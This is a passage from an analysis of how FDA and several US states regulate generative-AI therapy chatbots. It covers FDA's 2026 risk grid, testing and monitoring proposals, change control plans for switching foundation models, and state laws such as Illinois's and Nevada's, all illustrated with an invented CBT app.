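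That design may explain the disagreement. If fixed rules make the clinical decisions and the model only talks to the patient, people could reasonably differ on whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device. The clearance shows that a product containing a language model can be authorised.

UpDoc's design is less useful as a model for therapy. A dosing rule can stay fixed while a chatbot explains it in different words, but in CBT the conversation is a large part of the treatment. The invented app could get closer to UpDoc's design by using exercises written by its clinicians and having the model only introduce them and answer questions, but users would lose some of the flexibility that makes the app appealing.

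In March 2026, FDA gave a patient-facing generative AI product from RecovryAI a breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up review. Neither that designation nor UpDoc changes GAO's finding on mental health chatbots.

### The August 2026 discussion paper and its risk grid

FDA discusses evidence most fully in its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, which contains 26 questions. FDA says the paper does not set expectations for future marketing submissions or address whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

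Deployers may wait a long time for firmer guidance. Covington notes that FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance years later, while policy emerged from individual authorisations. The first company to get a therapy chatbot authorised may therefore do more to set the standard than the paper.

FDA's proposed risk framework has two axes. The horizontal axis records what the software does:

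- gives information without directing the user to act
- directs the user towards an action
- takes action under a clinician's supervision
- acts autonomously

The vertical axis shows how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Although both are only words, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high.

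*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm becomes more likely as software acts more independently, because fewer people can catch a mistake.

FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. A product for patients may rank higher than the same product for clinicians because patients can't check the answer. FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since one that starts with general information can end with instructions.

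The invented app does not occupy a single point on this grid.

| What the app does | Activity | Consequences of a wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how thoughts affect mood | Information only | Limited |
| Suggests planning a walk with a friend | Directs an action | Limited for most users |
| Responds to a hint of suicidal thoughts | Directs an action, or fails to | Severe |
| Takes a user through a course of CBT for depression | Directs actions; arguably autonomous treatment | Moderate to severe |

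The course of CBT is the hardest to place. FDA's examples of autonomous action include prescribing antibiotics and starting treatment for a stroke, and a chatbot that sets a thinking exercise does nothing so tangible. But if talking is the treatment, the app is treating people without a clinician present, which would put it at the far right. Either way, these conversations all happen in one text box, and any of them could turn to suicide. The deployer should therefore expect FDA to ask for the level of evidence that the crisis reply calls for, even if most conversations are about walks.

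Covington notes that the grid leaves open how much evidence each region would require and how it relates to the three device classes.

### Testing the finished product

FDA would evaluate the final product "and not the foundation model standing alone", so a deployer could not satisfy the agency with OpenAI's published safety scores. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that prompts, retrieved text, guardrails and the user interface can all change how a device performs.

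The evaluation would have two stages, benchmarking and then clinical confirmation, loosely based on how clinicians qualify. Benchmarking means running many tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and FDA would expect a selection of them suited to the device's use and risk. The right-hand column shows how each might apply to the invented app.

| Element | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | A user hints at a suicide plan over ten messages |
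| Staying within scope | A user begs for advice on changing her antidepressant dose |
| Showing uncertainty and deferring | A user asks for a promise that CBT will work for her |
| Clinical knowledge | The app offers an exercise to someone for whom it is unsuitable |
| Gathering information | A user reports exhaustion but hasn't mentioned heavy drinking |
| Calculation and measurement | The app adds up a depression questionnaire |
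| Communication | A user with limited reading skills asks what to do next |
| Consistency | The same message arrives in different words, or late in a long conversation |
| Performance across groups | Users express the same despair in different dialects |
| Conduct when taking actions | The app can contact a clinician (otherwise not applicable) |

FDA would expect whoever judges the results, whether a person or an AI, to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model developer. A deployer whose app runs on an OpenAI model might therefore need another company's model to grade it. Wilson Sonsini reports that FDA also asks whether outside organisations could hold secret test sets, which would help where public tests have leaked into training data.

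Lenz notes that FDA does not discuss how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary, although manufacturers normally derive the pass marks for their tests from those requirements. For example, nobody has established what share of veiled suicidal hints a CBT app may miss. The deployer would have to propose and defend a figure, and FDA has not indicated what it would accept.

### Five ways to confirm performance with people

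The FDA recognises that benchmarks may not capture what happens in real use. It describes five kinds of clinical confirmation, listed here in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. All five were designed for medical devices in general, and some suit therapy chatbots poorly.

Retrospective evaluation runs the product on past inputs from real patients. In a chatbot's case, those patients were replying to somebody else's words, so the method can test the chatbot's next message but not a whole conversation. Shadow deployment records the product's outputs during real care without showing them to anyone. It can't test a whole conversation either, because users don't see the chatbot's replies and so can't respond to them.

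Standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients, are well suited to testing conversation. An actor can hide a suicidal plan for half an hour and then report exactly when the chatbot detected it, without putting a patient at risk. The next method is adjudication, in which clinicians judge how the product handled real cases. The most demanding is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

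Only a prospective study can show that people's depression improves. Tests with actors playing users can't show this, and a clinician who approves of a transcript can't tell whether the user felt better a month later. FDA says clinical confirmation might not always require a prospective study, but a product that claims to treat depression is a poor candidate for an exception. Covington reads the paper as keeping FDA's existing standard of evidence, and the agency already requires clinical data for computerised behavioural therapy.

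The standard against which a chatbot should be compared is still undecided. FDA suggests measuring open-ended replies against the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. It also asks whether the right comparison is sometimes the care a person would otherwise get, which may be no care at all.

For the patient in the 2025 scenario, who refuses therapy, a waitlist seems a fairer comparison by that standard than the advisory committee acknowledged. But someone willing to use a therapy chatbot could probably also use ChatGPT for free. A trial against a general assistant would test whether the purpose-built product is any better, which is the question patients and insurers face. The deployer would have to record which version of the assistant the control group used, since the assistant would also change during the trial.

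FDA took comments on these questions until 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500, with competing recommendations. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that they came from patients, care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis grid but asks FDA to refine it. The Chamber, whose members include foundation model providers and device makers, warns that poor calibration in either direction could delay patients' access or discourage investment. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools.

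### Watching the app after release

FDA describes three kinds of monitoring in the discussion paper. The manufacturer could repeat its benchmarks on a schedule and whenever something changes, such as the underlying model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations against set criteria. The manufacturer could also track statistics to detect drift in the users, the data or the model. MedTech Dive reports that FDA would make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, though clinicians, hospitals and insurers might have a role.

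In September 2025, FDA asked for input on how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real-world use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists performance measures, data sources and triggers for reassessment among the topics.

Repeating benchmarks is the easiest for the invented app, because the deployer can reuse its regression test.

Having clinicians review a random sample of users is a poor way to find rare events. At the 0.15% rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, about 60 of the app's 40,000 weekly users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A 1% sample, or 400 users, would include 0.6 of those people on average, and none in more than half of all weeks. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, clinicians would have to review about 1,950 users, or nearly 5%.

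Finding mistakes is harder still. If the app mishandled 5% of those 60 users, or three people a week, the 1% sample would include one of them about every 33 weeks, and in that time the app would mishandle around 100 people.

The deployer can do better by choosing which conversations to read. Suppose the crisis detector catches 54 of the 60 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. One full-time clinician could then review all the flagged conversations, since there would be about 450 a week and reading them would take 38 hours at five minutes each.

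This leaves the six people the detector missed, who may be in the most danger because the app doesn't offer them help. A random sample of 400 unflagged users would include one of them about every four months. A second detector that works differently, perhaps an AI model that reads finished conversations, could find more. FDA asks whether such "supervisory agents" could help with monitoring and how to evaluate them. If the supervisor and the chatbot run on the same foundation model, they may miss the same hints.

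Regulators also use adverse-event reports. A device manufacturer must report to FDA, generally within 30 days, after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Patients, families and clinicians may report voluntarily, and the advisory committee wanted clear ways for them to do so.

Reports of harm will miss many cases. A user who feels worse may delete the app without telling anyone, and if a user dies, her family may not know she had it. Companies whose wellness apps fall outside FDA's device rules don't have to file these reports. When a deployer does receive a report, it can check its log of replies to see whether the fault is still affecting people.

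If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the quickest remedy is to roll back to the previous version. The deployer can restore an old system prompt in minutes, but it can restore an old model only while the provider still offers it. A deployer that switches models on the last day of the notice period therefore can't switch back. Switching a month earlier would keep that option open for a month. If the app uses a general model name, the deployer must have already tested a suitable pinned version, because it can't request whichever version the name previously pointed to.

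The deployer should also decide beforehand what result would trigger a rollback and who can order it at a weekend.

### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before release

FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after release. Innolitics has lobbied for this since 2024. It argues that a premarket study tests one model version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues after the model changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest, but it is right that FDA can learn little about the current model from a trial of a retired one.

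Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said at the 2025 advisory meeting that manufacturers should analyse drift before authorisation. He warned that FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Zuckerman doubted that an agency with FDA's resources could evaluate constantly changing systems at all.

Jacobson thought models evolve too quickly for the FDA to test them continuously, so he proposed that developers run the tests and the FDA audit how they do it. His proposal would suit a research team that reads every message, but it would be riskier with a company that writes easy tests, unless the auditors examined the questions as well as the scores.

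Other speakers wanted outsiders to help test and monitor chatbots. Leo Anthony Celi and a colleague from MIT asked FDA to require an interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test a chatbot. Miguel Amador of Complear Health called for independent bodies to take part in monitoring. Outside testing would make Jacobson's approach easier to trust, since people outside the company would also know the chatbot's failure rate.

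Abrams and Jacobson disagree less than they seem to. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but a manufacturer can show before authorisation how its product copes with change. It could run its trial on two model versions and compare the results. It could also apply its monitoring to a model known to be worse and show that the monitoring detects the problem. For example, the invented app's deployer could check whether its tests detect the worsening in self-harm replies that OpenAI measured between June and August 2026. If they don't, regulators have little reason to rely on a promise to monitor the next update.

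How much uncertainty FDA should accept also depends on the kind of failure. If a new model makes the exercises duller, a deployer with thousands of users will see completion rates fall within weeks and can reverse the change before it does much harm. A badly handled suicidal crisis is rare, hard to find in a sample of conversations and impossible to undo. Monitoring after release could reasonably replace some earlier evidence about engagement or tone, but it is a poor substitute for showing before release that the app responds safely to people at risk.

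FDA already accepts some uncertainty in the TEMPO pilot, but clinicians can take over Limbic's sessions, a safeguard the invented app lacks.

FDA seems unlikely to go further. Lenz notes that its guidance on benefits and risks already lets it authorise some devices while questions about effectiveness remain, with data to follow after release, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do so. She also thinks FDA may need new legal authority for some of the monitoring it describes. Until that changes, a company seeking authorisation for a depression chatbot should plan on a controlled trial before release and continuous monitoring afterwards.

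## Deciding whether a change needs new authorisation

After FDA authorises a chatbot, the manufacturer has to decide whether each later change needs new authorisation. Suppose FDA has granted a De Novo request for the invented app, which treats depression in adults and runs on a pinned version of a hosted model. FDA usually puts devices authorised this way in Class II, so the 510(k) rules govern the deployer's later changes.

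### The default rule for software changes

FDA (2025) restated the rule in its letter clearing UpDoc, the insulin app that talks to patients through a language model. A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a major change in the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Because the rule covers changes that could have such an effect, good test results alone do not show that a new 510(k) is unnecessary.

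Under FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a manufacturer can document a change without submitting a new 510(k) if the change only strengthens cybersecurity or returns the device to its cleared specification. Any other change generally requires a new 510(k) if it creates a new risk of significant harm, adds or alters a safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance. The manufacturer compares the device with the version FDA last cleared, so several small changes can together require a new 510(k).

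An edit to the system prompt may or may not need new authorisation. If a programmer accidentally deleted the line that forbids medication advice, the deployer can restore it and file a record. If the deployer adds an instruction to offer the helpline sooner, that alters a safeguard against suicide, so the guidance points towards a new 510(k) even though the edit should make the app safer. An instruction to tell users which disorder they probably have would change the intended use. Each of these edits might be one line long, so the deployer can't use length to decide which ones need new authorisation.

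Replacing the crisis detector almost certainly needs a new 510(k), because the detector is the app's main protection for suicidal users. A deployer that built its detector on OpenAI's omni-moderation-latest could replace it without knowing.

Moving to a new pinned version of the foundation model also takes one line of code, and it changes nearly everything users read. Because the model writes the therapy, this differs from an operating system update, which manufacturers can often document in their own records without seeking new authorisation. Even if 300 test conversations show no failures, the true failure rate could still be 1%, so the deployer would struggle to argue that the switch could not significantly affect safety.

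The same test applies when the deployer switches to another developer's model. The deployer then has more to check, because filters, refusals and usage policies differ between developers. But models from two developers may differ less than two generations of one developer's model, so a change of developer is a poor guide to how much the model has changed.

When a change needs no submission, the quality rules still require the manufacturer to review, approve and record it.

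### How a change control plan works

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets FDA review a change before the manufacturer makes it. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once FDA has authorised both, a change that follows the plan needs no new submission. Covington dates the first plans to 2020. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

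FDA's expectations for AI products are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updated guidance from December 2024. Jha, in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, points out that a plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a submission. It has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change in enough detail for the manufacturer to test it, and states whether the change will reach all users and whether the software will make it automatically.
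- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, measure performance against set limits and release the update.
- The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers what the changes do in combination.

Every change made under a plan has to stay within the device's intended use. A plan could let the invented app switch models, but it couldn't let the app start treating eating disorders. Changing the plan itself generally requires another submission.

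The plan also has to cover what happens on release. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), the update procedures include communication with users, monitoring for drift and adverse events, and a rollback plan. A new version also needs a new unique device identifier, a code that distinguishes it from other versions. This could help a clinician or FDA connect a complaint about a chatbot's reply with the model that produced it.

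The manufacturer should state in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan and, after an update, explain what changed. Under section 515C, FDA can also require the manufacturer to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It can revise the change and test again if the protocol allows, or it can submit a new 510(k). If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the default rule applies, and a significant change needs a new 510(k). If the manufacturer has not filed one, FDA treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, which makes selling it illegal.

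Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts above and a plan for notifying users. Most of the notification plans relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only a third used a message in the product. People rarely reread an app's instructions, so a therapy chatbot would need to notify users in the app.

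### UpDoc's plan

No authorised change control plan is known to cover replacing one language model with another. The closest is UpDoc's, which FDA authorised along with the company's product. UpDoc describes the product as the first cleared software device to use patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* refers to six categories of planned change but lists five:

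- adjustments to default values and clinical definitions
- updated references to insulin products
- new insulin-dosing features
- changes to the interface, including new languages
- new ways of entering data

None of them is a change of language model. If UpDoc wants to replace its model, it presumably has to apply the default rule. It could argue that the switch doesn't change the dosing calculation, as long as the new model still records patients' readings correctly. The invented app couldn't make this argument because it has no such calculation.

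UpDoc also has to meet stricter limits than any therapy chatbot could, because an insulin dose is either right or wrong, while clinicians often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was acceptable. UpDoc must pass 100% of its regression tests, keep its insulin dosing deterministic, and ensure that imported data exactly match what a patient would have typed.

One of the listed changes, adding references to newly approved insulins, is a more helpful precedent because it means FDA has accepted a plan that covers products that did not exist when it cleared the device. But FDA will have reviewed each new insulin separately before UpDoc adds it, and nobody reviews foundation models this way.

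### Why upstream changes fit badly

Under the default rule, a manufacturer whose device is "about to be" significantly changed must notify FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the changed version. A deployer that requests its model by a general name can't give this notice, because the new model is already answering users by the time the deployer finds out.

A change control plan rests on the same assumption, because the manufacturer must specify the change in advance. FDA wrote the guidance mainly for companies that retrain their own models. A prompt-only deployer can't describe how it will select training data or retrain the model, since the model developer does both and may disclose little about either.

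At the November 2025 advisory meeting, FDA stressed the need for such plans for generative products that adapt over time. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee weighs guardrails for generative AI*, the agency wanted manufacturers to define the ranges within which a model's parameters may shift without a new submission. A deployer calling a hosted model can't see its parameters, so it could only define ranges for the app's behaviour, such as how often the app fails to offer a crisis line.

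The quality rules have a similar gap. Lenz notes that they require verification after release when the design changes, while a generative product may drift without any distinct modification. She thinks that change control plans could help but that FDA may also have to update the rules.

Section 515C also makes authorisation harder for later entrants. A company that wants to show substantial equivalence to a device with a change control plan must use as its predicate the version FDA originally authorised, without the planned changes. If that version ran on a hosted model that has since been retired, the company could not run the predicate and could compare its product only with the old paperwork and saved transcripts.

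### Making a model switch a planned change

The deployer can solve the timing problem by pinning the app to a specific model version and treating its own adoption of a new version as the change. The deployer then knows when the change will happen, can test the new version beforehand and can postpone the switch until the provider retires the old one. This only works if the plan forbids general model names in every part of the app, including the crisis detector.

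Even if the deployer pins the current model, it cannot describe a replacement that nobody has built yet, so it would have to define acceptable replacements by their measured behaviour. The plan would cover any later version from the same developer that passes specified tests on specified scenarios within specified limits. The founder of Innolitics described such plans to FDA in 2024 as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved".

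FDA might reasonably object that this approves a test instead of a change, since a model can pass and still be worse in ways the test does not cover. The objection is weaker for successive releases that behave alike on a broad test than for a model that works in a new way, such as by speaking aloud or remembering earlier conversations. A plan could exclude models that work in new ways.

Repeated attempts also weaken a behavioural test. A model that fails 1% of crisis conversations has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. If the deployer ran the test ten times, rewording the prompt between runs without improving it, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40%. The plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts, and FDA should see the failed ones.

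The plan can name the old version as the fallback while the provider still offers it, and the scripted version after that. The deployer should include the scripted version in the original submission, because switching to it would otherwise be a significant change that FDA had never reviewed.

### An illustrative plan for the invented app

The following plan is an illustration. FDA has not reviewed or endorsed anything like it, and a real deployer would have to justify every number.

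| Element | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | A later pinned version from the same model developer, with prompt edits that keep the app's behaviour the same |
| Not permitted | General model names, another developer's model, a new crisis detector, a new disorder, users under 18 |
| Trigger | Eight months after the current version's release, or a retirement notice, whichever comes first |
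| Crisis test | 770 independent conversations per version; the 95% confidence interval for the increase in failures must stay below 2 percentage points |
| Caution test | Needless referrals in ordinary sessions may rise by no more than 5 percentage points |
| Therapy test | Clinicians rate 100 sessions per version without knowing which is which; the new version must complete at least 95% as many exercise steps |
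| Attempts | Two, the second with scenarios that the prompt's writers have not seen |
| Release | 5% of users for two weeks, then everyone |
| Stop rule | Go back at once if reviewers confirm a reply that encourages self-harm, if the service returns an unexpected model name, or if completed exercises fall by a fifth |
| Fallback | The old version while it lasts, then the scripted version |
| Notice | A message in the app a week before the switch, updated labelling and a new device identifier |

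Suppose the old version fails 8 of its 770 crisis test conversations. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, the new version passes with up to 14 failures. With 15, the upper end of the interval reaches 2.1 points, and the deployer cannot release the new version.

A limit of 2 points is still generous, because it allows the app to mishandle about one more person a week. With a limit of 1 point, the test would need about 1,550 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of passing a new model that is no worse than the old one, assuming both fail 1% of the time. FDA should probably decide whether the extra protection justifies roughly twice the clinicians' work.

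The deployer should compare each new version with the one FDA originally authorised. If it compared each version only with the previous one, failures could rise from 8 to 14, then to 18, then to 21, with every update passing the test. The app would then be failing 2.7% of crisis conversations instead of 1%. The original model may have been retired by the third update, so the deployer has to save that model's results and replies, and keep the scenarios and grading standards unchanged.

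The two-week trial with 5% of users cannot confirm that the app is safe in a crisis, because it would include only 2,000 people a week, of whom about three might show signs of suicidal planning. It is mainly useful for finding more routine problems, such as error messages or users abandoning their exercises.

The plan removes FDA's 90-day review from the earlier schedule but adds the two-week trial, so a switch takes 104 days instead of 180. For Claude Opus 5.5, the deployer could start switching to a successor as late as 10 June 2027, instead of 26 March. OpenAI's 92 days' notice for GPT-4.1 would still have been too short, so under the plan the deployer starts without waiting for a notice. If a model lasts one year and the deployer starts the switch at eight months, it can still return to the old model for 18 days after the new one is fully released.

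The stop rule's name check would miss a change that the model developer made without renaming the model. The deployer could run test conversations every night and switch to the fallback if failures rose without explanation, but it would then be using the plan to reverse a change it had not chosen. A contract requiring the developer to give notice of changes would serve users better.

### What FDA has asked about third-party changes

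FDA's August 2026 discussion paper treats upstream changes as a separate problem. According to Arnold & Porter, three sources of change concern the agency: updates or retraining initiated by the manufacturer, ongoing evolution of the model, and updates by a third-party model developer. FDA names change control plans as one way to handle some anticipated changes.

According to Innolitics, two of the paper's 26 questions are directly relevant to the invented app. Question 22 covers which changes a manufacturer may handle within its own quality system. Question 24 covers updates to third-party models, including how a manufacturer should detect and assess them. A manufacturer that repeats its benchmarks after a change would use the results from before authorisation as the baseline.

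Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* adds that monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own. A deployer can monitor the foundation model only by sending test messages and reading changelogs. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that she expects FDA to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

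Commenters on the paper gave FDA competing advice, and no published account of their comments shows agreement on upstream changes. An earlier consultation, on monitoring AI devices in real-world use, gives some idea of where the groups stand. MedTech Dive reported that device companies wanted FDA to use its existing rules instead of adding requirements. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, and medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for reporting.

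The device companies' position works fairly well for changes that the model developer announces, because existing quality rules cover them. Those rules are much weaker when the developer doesn't announce a change, because a small deployer may find out only from its own tests or its users' complaints.

For question 22, FDA could sort changes by how they might affect a user in crisis and whether the deployer can undo them. A deployer should only need to document a new greeting that it can reverse in a minute. The same could apply to a new foundation model if the app used it only to introduce prewritten exercises. If the model answers suicidal users, replacing it should require either an authorised change plan or a new submission. FDA would still have to write examples, because a deployer under pressure to release an update will find reasons to classify it as minor.

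### Deployers that need no plan

A deployer whose app is outside FDA review doesn't have to meet these requirements. If it sells stress exercises as a wellness product, it can switch to a new model immediately, without testing it or telling FDA. A competitor that has completed a clinical trial and won authorisation would need at least three months to make the same switch, and its users might wonder why its app still runs on an older model.

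This gives companies a reason to stay outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wants to be "the guinea pig". The boundary between a wellness product and a device is more abrupt than any line on FDA's proposed risk grid, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its comments on the grid that abrupt category lines lead manufacturers to design around the lines instead of the actual risk.

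Delaying an update can help or harm users. OpenAI's October 2025 update improved results in its self-harm tests by six percentage points. If that gain carried over to the invented app's 60 at-risk users a week, waiting 90 days for the FDA would have meant about 46 more bad replies. The same wait would have prevented about 51 bad replies from the regression between June and August 2026. OpenAI's tests concentrate on difficult conversations, so the real numbers would probably be smaller. An authorised plan is better than a fixed wait because the deployer can adopt an improvement after testing it and reject a regression.

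Hogan Lovells advises companies that believe they may sell without authorisation to write down their reasoning, which can make enforcement less severe if FDA asks questions. A chatbot company's document can go out of date whenever the underlying model changes, because the new version may start making diagnoses. A careful company selling a wellness chatbot without authorisation would therefore run much the same tests as an authorised one, but it would pay for them voluntarily while its competitors did not.

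FDA could reduce this advantage without bringing every wellness chatbot into full review. It could limit enforcement discretion to companies that pin their models and test each new version before release. FDA cannot set that condition for software that the statute excludes from the definition of a device. For those products, any duty to test an update would have to come from Congress, the states or the courts.

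## State laws on who may offer therapy

States decide who may work as a psychologist, counsellor or social worker, and since mid-2025 several have extended that licensing power to software. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. An app maker's survey, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), counts six states. It leaves out Colorado and Maine and adds Utah, whose law mostly concerns how such chatbots behave.

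State laws on therapy chatbots differ in what they prohibit, and "ban" is a misleading description of some of them. Illinois prohibits companies from providing therapy through a chatbot, while Tennessee prohibits them from presenting a chatbot as a therapist. A deployer selling one app nationwide therefore has to read each state's statute.

### Illinois requires a licensed person

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806), which took effect in August 2025, prohibits individuals and companies from acting to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy includes any service to diagnose, treat "or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" makes this definition much broader than the FDA's definition of a device. An app that teaches people to handle stress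 can fall under the Illinois Act even if the FDA's definition doesn't cover it.

The act exempts religious counselling and peer support. It also exempts self-help materials and educational resources that anyone can obtain, as long as they are not presented as therapy. A workbook clearly qualifies, but the act does not make clear whether a chatbot that answers each user individually counts as "materials" or a "resource" at all.

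Hiring a psychologist would not solve the deployer's problem, because Illinois does not let licensed professionals use AI to communicate therapeutically with clients or to "detect emotions or mental states". They may use it for scheduling, billing, notes and similar tasks. The invented app's crisis detector arguably detects mental states, so a psychologist who supervised the app could break a rule that does not apply when nobody supervises it, even though the law is meant to put professionals in charge.

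The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can, after a hearing, fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not define what counts as one violation. If the app's 40,000 weekly users are spread across the country in proportion to population, about 1,500 live in Illinois. The maximum fine is $10,000 if offering the app counts as one violation, and about $15 million if each Illinois user counts as one.

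### Nevada and California

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 2025, prohibits anyone who "operates or provides" an AI system from stating or implying that it can give professional mental health care, or calling it a therapist, counsellor or anything similar. They also may not make available a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional care if a person provided it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000, and a division of the state health department can investigate and sue.

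In a prompt-only chatbot, the system prompt is the closest thing to specific programming. A prompt that takes users through a course of CBT for depression would be hard to defend. ChatGPT can hold much the same conversation, but the second rule probably doesn't cover it because OpenAI sells it as a general assistant.

Nevada also exempts advertisements and statements about self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care. The exemption does not mention the programming rule, so a deployer could advertise its app as self-help and still violate the law through what it wrote in the prompt.

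California regulates only claims about professional credentials. Its older laws on professional titles expressly covered people and corporations that misrepresented themselves as medical providers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends those laws to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses a protected title in its advertising or functionality. The bill also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice, and each use of a prohibited title or wording is a separate violation. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*.

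Licensing boards enforce the California law and can seek injunctions. The law sets no fine of its own and relies on remedies already in the licensing laws. It does not prohibit a chatbot from delivering CBT as long as the chatbot is described honestly.

California legislators tried to go further in 2026 with SB 903. The bill would have barred companies from advertising psychotherapy delivered by companion chatbots and from letting AI make therapeutic decisions without a licensed professional's review and approval, according to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) shows that the bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September.

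### The laws enacted in 2026

Five more states acted this year, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Vermont's law took effect in June, Tennessee's and Maine's in July and Colorado's in August. Rhode Island's follows on 1 January 2027. The eight states with laws on therapy or therapeutic claims, California included, divide as follows:

| State | Claims the company may not make | Does it restrict the service itself? | What it requires of clinicians |
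|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | That it offers therapy | Yes | A licensed person must conduct therapy and may not delegate the conversation to AI |
| Nevada | That the system gives professional care or is a therapist | Yes, if specifically programmed for it | AI only for administrative support |
| Maine | That it offers therapy | Yes | A licensed person must provide it |
| Rhode Island | That it offers therapy | Yes | A licensed person must conduct it; AI may not make independent decisions |
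| Vermont | That it offers mental health services | Yes | A professional must provide them, except in approved research |
| Colorado | That the system provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist | No | Must take part in real time when AI communicates therapeutically |
| Tennessee | That the system is a qualified mental health professional | No | No limit on their own use of AI tools |
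| California | That a licensed human is giving the advice; protected titles | No | None in AB 489 |

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* does not ban AI therapy chatbots, although both of Becker's lists of states with such bans include Colorado. The bill as introduced would have made it unlawful for any company to offer psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it. The enacted version drops that prohibition and, for companies, keeps only a limit on what they may represent in an AI system's "advertising, interface, or outputs". They may not represent that the system provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's services, or that users' data has protection comparable to a therapist's confidentiality.

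Colorado exempts self-help, coaching and similar wellness tools if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. A second exemption covers products that FDA has authorised, or placed under enforcement discretion, to deliver behavioural health interventions, but only if they do not diagnose or treat a disorder. That condition leaves few products eligible, since companies generally seek FDA authorisation because their products treat a disorder.

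Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. In Tennessee, a violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and the attorney general and people harmed can sue, according to Appalach-AI's *Tennessee Bans AI Mental Health Chatbots*, which relies on a law firm's analysis. Companion chatbot laws in twelve states also contain rules against misrepresenting licensed services, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Missouri's legislature sent its governor another ban on therapy chatbots, SB 1019, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), but Missouri was not on Ruder's list in November.

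Vermont's law makes an exception for research under a review board, in a provision quoted by DHInsights. The exception matters because the FDA wants trials. Illinois and Nevada have no equivalent, so a company testing a therapy chatbot in Illinois would have to argue that enrolled volunteers are not "the public".

### "Therapy" and "self-help exercises"

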